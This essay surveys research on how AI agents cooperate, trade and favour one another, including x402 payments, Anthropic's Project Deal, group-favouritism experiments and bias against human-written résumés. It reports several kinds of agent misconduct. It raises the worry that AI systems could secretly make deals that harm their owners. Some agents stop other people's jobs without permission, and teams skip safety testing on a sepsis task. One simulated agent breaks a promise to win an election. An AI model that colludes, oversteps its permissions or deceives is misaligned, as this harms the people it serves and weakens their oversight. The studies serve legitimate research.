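Language models can already do some of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 strategies that other people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing names in the code. In another experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other and could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. Agents told to deceive did not do much better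 than their opponents.

A representative like this would need control over whatever it promises. Bill's program can't commit to handing over his cap if Bill can take it back, so he would first have to put the cap somewhere he can't reach. He would also have to trust the program, since he can't check the deal himself. If Yudkowsky is right that AI systems could secretly make deals with each other, Bill's program might make one that harms him.

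Hadfield and Koh point out that principals can benefit from choosing agents that are less desperate for a deal than they are. But if everyone chooses a tough negotiator, deals that would have benefited both sides may fall through. And although an excellent agent can make a person easier to deal with, it can't create demand among AI systems for what that person is selling.

### Can AI systems really read each other?

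The programs in these games are short pieces of code that specify what they will do. Today's AI systems are neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Hadfield and Koh describe the workings of these networks as still largely mysterious. Someone with a complete copy of a network could still be unable to predict whether it will keep a promise.

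Two AI systems could get around this by writing a short program for each deal and giving it control of the money or goods. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think this would also help with oversight, because people can inspect and test the program even though they can't read the network that wrote it. But people could also make this kind of commitment, by putting their own money under the control of such a program.

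MIRI's essay also calls neural networks inscrutable, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on superintelligences being able to read what people can't. He suggests that they could reason about each other's likely code without knowing it exactly. That may be possible, but no one has demonstrated it with today's networks.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses a more ambitious plan, in which AI systems read each other's code and merge their goals into one shared goal. It argues that this probably would not work quite as planned. An AI system's goals may not exist anywhere as a formula that another system could copy, and a system could show its partner code other than what it runs.

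Owners have reasons to prevent such inspection too. A company that has spent billions on a model is unlikely to show it to a competitor's AI system. The company can examine its own model much more closely than any trading partner can, which could help it detect secret deals. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they had better information about each other. Keeping models private should therefore make this kind of cooperation harder.

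Even short programs have been hard to analyse reliably in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read their opponents' code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The same paper cites a 2026 benchmark in which language models that reasoned better were also quicker to cheat in one-shot games. Greater intelligence alone does not seem to make AI systems trust each other.

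### How well do groups of AI agents work together now?

Cooperation between AI agents should be easiest when they are copies of one model working on the same task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The programmers could use shared files but not message each other.

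One job was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers chose numbers that made it impossible to meet both. They ran most versions of the experiment about 30 times.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second job was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams were again worse on safety, by 3 to 17 points, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. More capable models are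 therefore not reliably better at working in teams.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

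Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Teams did best when one agent was in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis job, these two changes brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

Missing a sepsis patient saves money, so the teams that did worse on safety tended to do better on cost. These results are therefore not quite evidence that teams get less done. The study builds on earlier work by Shen and colleagues, which found that organisations of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned.

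Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a situation closer to trade, in which each agent works for a different person and all the agents need the same limited resource. They compared these groups of agents with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The others involved a software release, a fully booked clinic, and group bookings or food orders. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other.

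| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of included changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

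When agents sharing the computing budget could not communicate, they did even worse, reaching only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Larger groups also had more agents that never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

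The group bookings show how well an AI representative might serve someone today. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent serving the whole group honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. In 65% to 77% of runs with separate agents, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

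Copies of a model can also hinder each other by thinking alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to choose between two services with limited capacity. To finish the most jobs, they needed to split up, but they all had the same information and could not see each other's choices. When all nine picked the same service, they finished fewer jobs than they could have expected to finish by choosing at random with the right odds.

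None of these experiments compared AI partners with human ones, so they can't show which are easier for an AI agent to deal with. They do show that AI agents have transaction costs with each other too, but many of those costs may be temporary. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with Opus 5. When they stopped agents from checking out before reading their messages, the agents honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% without that change. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, which was higher than the single agent's rate.

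## Do today's AI systems favour other AI systems over people?

An AI system might also pass over people simply because it favours other AI systems, even when a person offers the same thing on the same terms. To test for this, different researchers have measured whether language models prefer text written by an AI, give more to a partner labelled as AI, or believe an AI source more readily.

A model can do any of these without preferring AI systems as trading partners. For example, a shopping agent that tends to choose products with AI-written adverts might buy from a person who used a chatbot to write one. A direct test would offer a model two deals that differed only in whether the other party was a person or an AI system, and would penalise the model for choosing badly. The main experiments so far do only part of this.

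### Models prefer text that an AI wrote

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a language model. The descriptions covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Nobody told the models who had written each description. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

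The AI-written descriptions might simply have been better, so the researchers gave some of the same choices to people. Like the AI systems, these people did not know who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written version.

| Item and author of the AI version | Chosen by people | Chosen by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
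| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The product result is hard to explain by quality, since people mostly preferred the adverts that people had written. The gap is much smaller for papers and films, and there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The comparison also used only 13 people, with six for each kind of item. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are several generations behind those in use now.

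The models' taste seems to be for AI writing in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, went back to the same data and checked whether each model favoured its own writing over that of the other four. Any such preference came to about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the test would almost certainly have caught one of 5 points. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the answer matters to its business, but anyone can recompute the figures from public data.)

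A seller could therefore get most of the benefit by having any good model write the advert. Laurito and colleagues worry that people would end up paying for AI writing help just to avoid being overlooked, which would work like a tax. Their more speculative worry is that if only AI-run businesses had access to the best writing models, AI agents might gradually come to deal mostly with each other, even if none of them chose partners based on whether they were AI or human.

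Favouritism towards AI could already be harming job applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 real résumés written before AI writing tools were common and had language models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and chose which was stronger.

After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which is equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. Two smaller models had gaps of 28 and 12 points, and the smallest showed no bias towards its own summaries. Three of the large models tended to pick their own version even when human judges thought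 the applicant's was better.

The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but much of it may be the same general preference for AI writing. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were weak and mixed, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama 3.3's gap from 79 points to 30, though GPT-4o's only fell from 82 to 61. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points.

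Newer models favour text they are told is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All ten scored a text higher when a label said it was their own than when a label said it was not. Without labels, the preference for their own text disappeared once the researchers excluded two models whose scores distinguished poorly between texts.

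### Whose answers do models believe?

An agent that trusts AI sources more than people might accept an AI system's claims about a product, or give it a job that a person could do better. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested part of this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered questions on science, logic and the lengths of lines after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer.

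The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the seven participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as people. The 11.8% rate is too close to 13.3% to count as a difference. The models therefore gave extra weight to AI majorities but did not clearly discount human ones.

The models did discount some groups. When the researchers assigned a model to a meaningless "blue" group and all seven wrong answers came from the "green" group, it went along with them only 4.2% of the time. Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to defer to people, which would keep them from discounting human opinions in the same way. Alternatively, models may already assume that unlabelled participants are human, in which case adding the label would change little.

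Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the difference. They then followed an unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time, and the extra influence of an AI majority was no longer statistically detectable. An agent that reasons before it buys may therefore be less open to this kind of influence.

Trust can also depend on how researchers ask about it. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), eight models from 2024 rated their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

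The same models then had to bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm, after seeing ten past predictions from each. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. A model that chose only on accuracy would therefore have backed the algorithm half the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models backed it 70% of the time. Even on heart disease, where the bias was smallest, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the human expert in 35%.

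Much of this had changed by January 2026, when the researchers repeated both tests with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. The average trust ratings were close to neutral, and the models were much better at betting on the predictor with the stronger record. Their bets still leaned slightly towards algorithms, but this effect was only borderline statistically significant. Results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current agents would choose a supplier.

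Models can also be too positive about AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. This bias might influence someone's choice of career, but it has little to do with which trading partners a model would prefer.

### Do they share less with people?

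The allocation experiment in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to trade, because the agents had points to hand out. The researchers divided 64 AI agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to share points between two others, and giving one of them more meant giving the other less. A choice near the middle treated both about equally.

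When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. When Wang and colleagues told them that the other group consisted entirely of people, the agents favoured neither group, even though the groups now divided AI from humans. The researchers think the models picked up a habit of favouring their own side from human writing, but also learned a norm of treating people fairly, which holds that habit back.

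Being labelled as AI can even be a disadvantage. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that players labelled human did better in a game than those labelled AI.

If training produced a norm of fairness towards people, different training might weaken it. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on about 12,000 invented documents about the people who use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one version of the documents and to exploit them in another, but the tasks and settings were the same.

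The copies then played a trust game. Each copy started with $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player decided how much to return. After seeing a record of ten fair exchanges, the model trained on stories of exploitation sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. The model trained on stories of helpfulness sent about $8.60 to each.

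The exploitation-trained model was even harsher toward people with a bad record. It sent 8 cents to a person who had kept nearly everything in past games, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. OLMo, a second open-weight model, showed a smaller difference, sending $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

Kumar and colleagues found that the model's beliefs about users began to shift even when these documents made up only 1% of its training text. AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their products, and future models may well be trained on them. How fairly a model treats people may therefore depend partly on how its training text describes them, which developers can influence.

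### Agents copy the favouritism they see

The most extensive experiment on group favouritism used only AI agents, with no human participants. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small simulated societies using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and had access to a log of what it and its partners had given and received.

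Chen then gave every agent a series of separate choices that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether it could see the group names or the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's member minus the points it gave to the other group's member. A score of 10 means its own group's member got everything, and zero means an even split.

Earlier studies of this kind, including the one by Wang and colleagues, had agents share out points they could not keep. Chen ran the test that way and also with an option to keep some or all of the points. Among the 12 models that had favoured their own group most on the name alone, this option reduced the typical effect of the name from about 6 points to about 2.

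| Model | Effect of group name when giving is free | Effect of group name when giving has a cost | Extra favouritism from seeing the log, when giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

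To find out why, Chen changed the instructions one phrase at a time. In the version where agents could not keep any points, they gave all ten to one side more than half of the time. Deleting a sentence that reminded them they would receive nothing cut this to 25%. Adding the option to keep points cut it to zero, and the agents kept about four points and split the rest almost evenly. Chen argues that when nothing is at stake, the group names are the only thing in the instructions to act on, so the model plays the part of a loyal member. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that keeps four points can favour its own side by at most six.

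Once giving required a sacrifice, the agents' choices depended more on what they had seen than on the group names. In most societies, agents had started out favouring their own group and could see in the log that everyone else did too. Their favouritism grew stronger the longer this went on, then levelled off. It also extended to strangers who had a group's name but had never played.

This could mean that the agents had grown attached to their groups, or that they were copying what they saw. Chen tested these explanations by replacing the real log with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

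| Model | Favouritism after seeing each group favour itself | After seeing everyone split evenly | After seeing its own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All 18 models gave more to the other group when their fellow group members did. This is strong evidence for copying, because an agent loyal to its own group should not do this.

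Copying also explains the results of two of the three models that split evenly in the main test. GPT-6 Astra gave five points to each side from the first round, and so did the copies of it that made up the rest of the society. The log therefore contained only even splits, and Astra had no favouritism to copy. When Chen showed it an invented log in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group too. It followed the other agents' behaviour much more than its own, scoring 5.0 when it saw only their past choices and 0.2 when it saw only its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way.

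Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, hardly favoured its own side even after seeing everyone else do so, but it did copy generosity towards the other group. Chen concludes that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. The source of that reluctance is unclear, but if developers can deliberately train models to have it, it would be a useful safeguard for people who deal with AI agents.

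An individual's past behaviour could matter more than its group. Chen also invented logs in which each group generally favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, by as much as 8.9 points, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

None of this shows how the agents would treat people, because the groups were arbitrary and every member was an AI agent. If the same pattern held between AI systems and people, a person with a good record could win business from an AI system with a bad one, but newcomers would have a harder time. When an agent switched groups, most of the OpenAI models gave about nine points to an established member of the new group and one to the newcomer. People might be in the newcomer's position if they tried to enter a market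 where AI agents had long dealt mainly with each other.

The size of these effects also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Chen rewrote them in plain prose, the log no longer influenced GPT-4.1 mini, but it still influenced nine stronger models under all four wordings Chen tried. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model.

### Cooperating with a lookalike

AI systems could favour each other out of pure self-interest. In the cap-swapping game from the previous section, Bill and Rose each do better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does. Suppose Bill knew that Rose thought so much like him that she would probably make the same choice. If he hands over his cap, he gets 2 points when she does the same and nothing when she doesn't. If he keeps it, he gets 1 point when she keeps hers and 3 when she hands hers over. Handing it over then gives him more points on average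 if the chance of a matching choice is above three quarters. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because Bill's choice doesn't cause Rose's.

Many language models reason this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after giving them a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the increase came by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and less as the score rose further.

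The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the good of both players, so they were not cooperating out of loyalty to other AI systems. Their cooperation could still work against people. When models read each other's reasoning and judged how similar they were, they consistently rated each other as very similar. Kundu and colleagues did not test how models would rate a person, but the score might be much lower, and a model that reasoned this way would then have less cause to cooperate with that person. The effect may be weaker in a real market, because the models found it much harder to cooperate in games with more than two players.

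## What happens when AI agents buy and sell today?

Some developers now give AI agents money and let them spend it without asking first. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer puts money in an agent's digital wallet, usually as a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The agent then pays for whatever it needs to finish a task, such as computing power, up-to-date information from the web, an automated security check of its code or help from a more capable AI model.

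Agents also shop for people and businesses. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists booking travel and reordering stock among the tasks they already do.

### How an agent pays

The most widely used system built for agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It revives a web status code, 402 or "Payment Required", that had long gone unused. A purchase takes four steps, which Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, sets out:

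1. The agent asks an online service for something, such as a page of data.
2. The service replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent repeats its request and attaches a signed permission to take that amount from its wallet.
4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the permission and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. The facilitator also pays the ledger's processing fee.

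Most services charge for each request, and the prices are tiny. According to Grigera Naón, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments were for less than 10 cents. A card company's processing fee could be more than that. Cheap payments therefore remove one transaction cost that can stop a small trade, as a 5-cent cost did in the meal example.

Prices this low can't pay for much human labour. Someone doing each job by hand for 10 cents would have to finish 150 an hour to earn $15. People can still earn money from these sales, but mostly by owning the services that make them.

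Card companies are adapting the same system for ordinary shopping. Mastercard, Visa, Stripe and Google are among the 40 members of a foundation that has supported x402 since July 2026. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which builds on x402 but also works with cards. Agent Pay lets personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, buy from retailers and pay for government services, including parking tickets.

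In a Mastercard video that Roberts describes, the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to run a social media campaign. The agent has to pay for advertising space, images, music and a script. It could buy the music from a musician or from an AI service, and choices like this will affect how much of the money goes to people for their work.

### How much do agents really spend?

In mid-2025, Chainalysis counted only about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to start. By the third quarter of 2026, the running total had passed 138 million. Developers also began using their wallets sooner, with the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment falling from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

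A count of payments is a poor measure of trade, though, because people can pay themselves. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, which covers most of the period behind the Chainalysis count. The payments came to $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The researchers sorted them by what the ledger could prove:

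- 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money only went round a closed group of wallets. These payments made up 54% of the value.
- 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, for example ones that had all received their money from the same source.
- 15% went to a wallet with no known link to the payer.

In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to one account. About 98% of the money that account received went back to the operator. Such payments cost the operators almost nothing because facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $356,000 in fees.

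Payments between linked wallets could be genuine. A company that manages wallets for many customers would leave a similar trail, and those customers might be making real purchases. Even if all of these payments were genuine, real trade would total at most $20.3 million. Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone to a service in the main public catalogue from a payer with no known link to it. The catalogue advertised more than 25,000 items on Base, but they belonged to just 811 recipients, of whom only 249 had ever earned at least $10.

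Hodge, of the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much of the spending came from AI agents. This is difficult because a simple script that pays for the same data every morning leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left about half of the money.

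Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. The looser one classed a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Such payers accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money. Only 0.6% passed the stricter test, which also required months of activity and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller.

| | Ling and colleagues, Base only | Hodge, Base, Solana and Polygon |
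|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments | $44.1 million | $52.7 million |
| After removing fictitious or suspicious payments | $20.3 million | $25.6 million |
| Looser estimate of agents' spending | – | $1.9 million |
| Strictest estimate | $187,861 reached a listed service | about $154,000 came from likely agents |

The two strictest estimates are close, but they measure different things. Hodge's estimate could also be too low, since an agent that always paid one service the same price would fail both tests. Even so, a 2026 update to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about one payment system on Base. The system had handled 432,913 payments worth only $130,171, and most of that money came from circular transfers on a single day.

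Agents seem to spend very little through x402 so far. Hodge puts the amount at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. By comparison, the 69 agents in Anthropic's Project Deal spent about $4,000 in a week.

### Are AI systems paying each other?

Blockchains identify wallets but not their owners, so they don't show how much of this money goes from one AI system to another. In most of Grigera Naón's examples, a developer's agent buys from an online service. When an agent pays a stronger AI model for help, software is on both sides of the sale, but the money still goes from the developer to whoever runs the model.

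Some AI agents have their own wallets for receiving payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes agents in a public registry whose customers pay them directly or through an escrow account, which holds the money and releases it later. On Base, 669 reviews of such agents include a reference to an x402 payment. The customers could be people or other agents.

Ling and colleagues found that money flows from many payers to a central account and mostly stops there. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common. This pattern suggests that few agents earn money from one another and spend it again. If agents were trading among themselves, many wallets would both buy and sell, as in the imagined economy where one AI system sells steel to another and spends the money on electricity. The pattern is weak evidence of whether the sales are genuine, because an ordinary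 shop with many customers would produce it too.

These figures leave out much of the shopping that personal agents do. Hodge lists four new payment standards for agents, and only x402's full volume is visible on public ledgers. A card purchase through Agent Pay would not appear there. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that the market was at "a bit of a turning point", but he has a product to sell and the article gives no sales figures. A person's agent buying from an ordinary retailer may already be more common than one AI system paying another, though there is no reliable count of either.

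### Agents that bargain for people

Project Deal shows more about how agents trade, because Anthropic knew whom each one represented and what it was trying to buy or sell. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted adverts, made offers and agreed prices on Slack, the company's messaging system.

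Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, meaning that people exchanged their belongings based on its deals. All the agents in that market used Opus, and they offered more than 500 items and made the 186 deals. Employees did not know which market was real, or that the models differed, until after they had answered a survey.

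Because the same items appeared in several markets, Anthropic could estimate what a better agent was worth.

| Result | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Number of deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | About 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

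Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these price differences are large. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65.

Most of this advantage is a transfer between people, because a better price for the buyer is a worse one for the seller, and vice versa. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel, leaving the price about 23 cents higher. The extra deals could be a real gain, but some may have been taken from people with Haiku. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly less than a quarter of the 782 deals across all four markets, so there is no clear sign that giving everyone a better agent increased trade.

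People with the weaker agent did not notice that they were doing worse. Participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. These people saw the results from all four markets side by side. In an ordinary market, people would see only their own agent's deals and be even less likely to notice.

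Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the difference. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

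Some mistakes had more to do with what the agents knew. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which a person would be unlikely to do. Another claimed to have just moved house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Even so, 46% of the people asked said they would pay for a similar service.

The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, and nothing in the setup encouraged them to trick the agents. Still, the experiment shows that agents can complete ordinary trades for people and that an agent's quality affects who gains. If better agents cost more in a real market, richer people would tend to get better prices. No people bargained in the experiment, so it cannot show whether an AI agent would rather deal with another agent than with a person.

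### Do AI agents get more out of a trade than people do?

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI agents in the same trading game. Each of three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both gain when the first player trades it to the second for a green chip. The players take turns proposing trades, and after nine turns each keeps whatever value they have gained.

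The researchers first had 216 people play 144 games for real money. They then gave the same starting chips and private values to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to a program written for the game, which they call a Bayesian agent. It estimates how much the other players value each colour and updates its estimates whenever someone accepts or refuses a trade. Each type of player played only against its own type.

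In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions, Gemini achieved 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. The specialised Bayesian agents therefore produced larger gains from trade than people did, but the general-purpose language models did not. The AI agents also finished almost instantly and at little cost, which could matter more than the gains to an AI system whose time is valuable.

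People and GPT-4o got similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused.

Generosity does little harm to a group of identical agents, since whatever one gives away, another receives. But an agent that bargained this generously for a person could lose a lot to a tougher opponent. Qian and colleagues warn about this but did not test it, because they never had different types of player bargain with each other. For the same reason, their results can't show whether a person or an AI agent would win against the other. Newer models may bargain quite differently. The researchers tried two, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither could reliably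 propose valid trades.

### Agents that must earn to keep running

Each agent in Project Deal and the chip game had a budget and instructions to trade. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what agents would do if they needed resources to keep running but had no instructions about trading. They placed six identical agents, built on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus a small amount for each call to the model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero.

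The agents could create energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could also send messages, give each other energy and elect a leader. The leader decided who got the puzzles in six of the 12 main worlds, and the software assigned them at random in the other six.

Across these 12 worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and transferred energy to each other 86 times. In 34 of these transfers, the recipient did not have enough energy for the next day's charge, and in 30 of those it was still running afterwards. The agents also made 18 loans. Some candidates for leader offered puzzles in return for votes. One promised a puzzle to a supporter, won the election, gave all three puzzles to other agents and then admitted breaking its promise.

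Exchange was still a small part of these economies. The 86 transfers moved about 135 units, less than 4% of the energy the agents started with or earned, and two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

Zhang and Shang then changed the rules in more sets of four worlds. When they removed an instruction telling the agents to survive, the agents still made 46 transfers. When they let agents continue after running out of energy, the agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching original worlds, though they still competed for puzzles and made more promises about who would get them. A real need for energy therefore seems to explain the transfers better than the wording of the instructions does.

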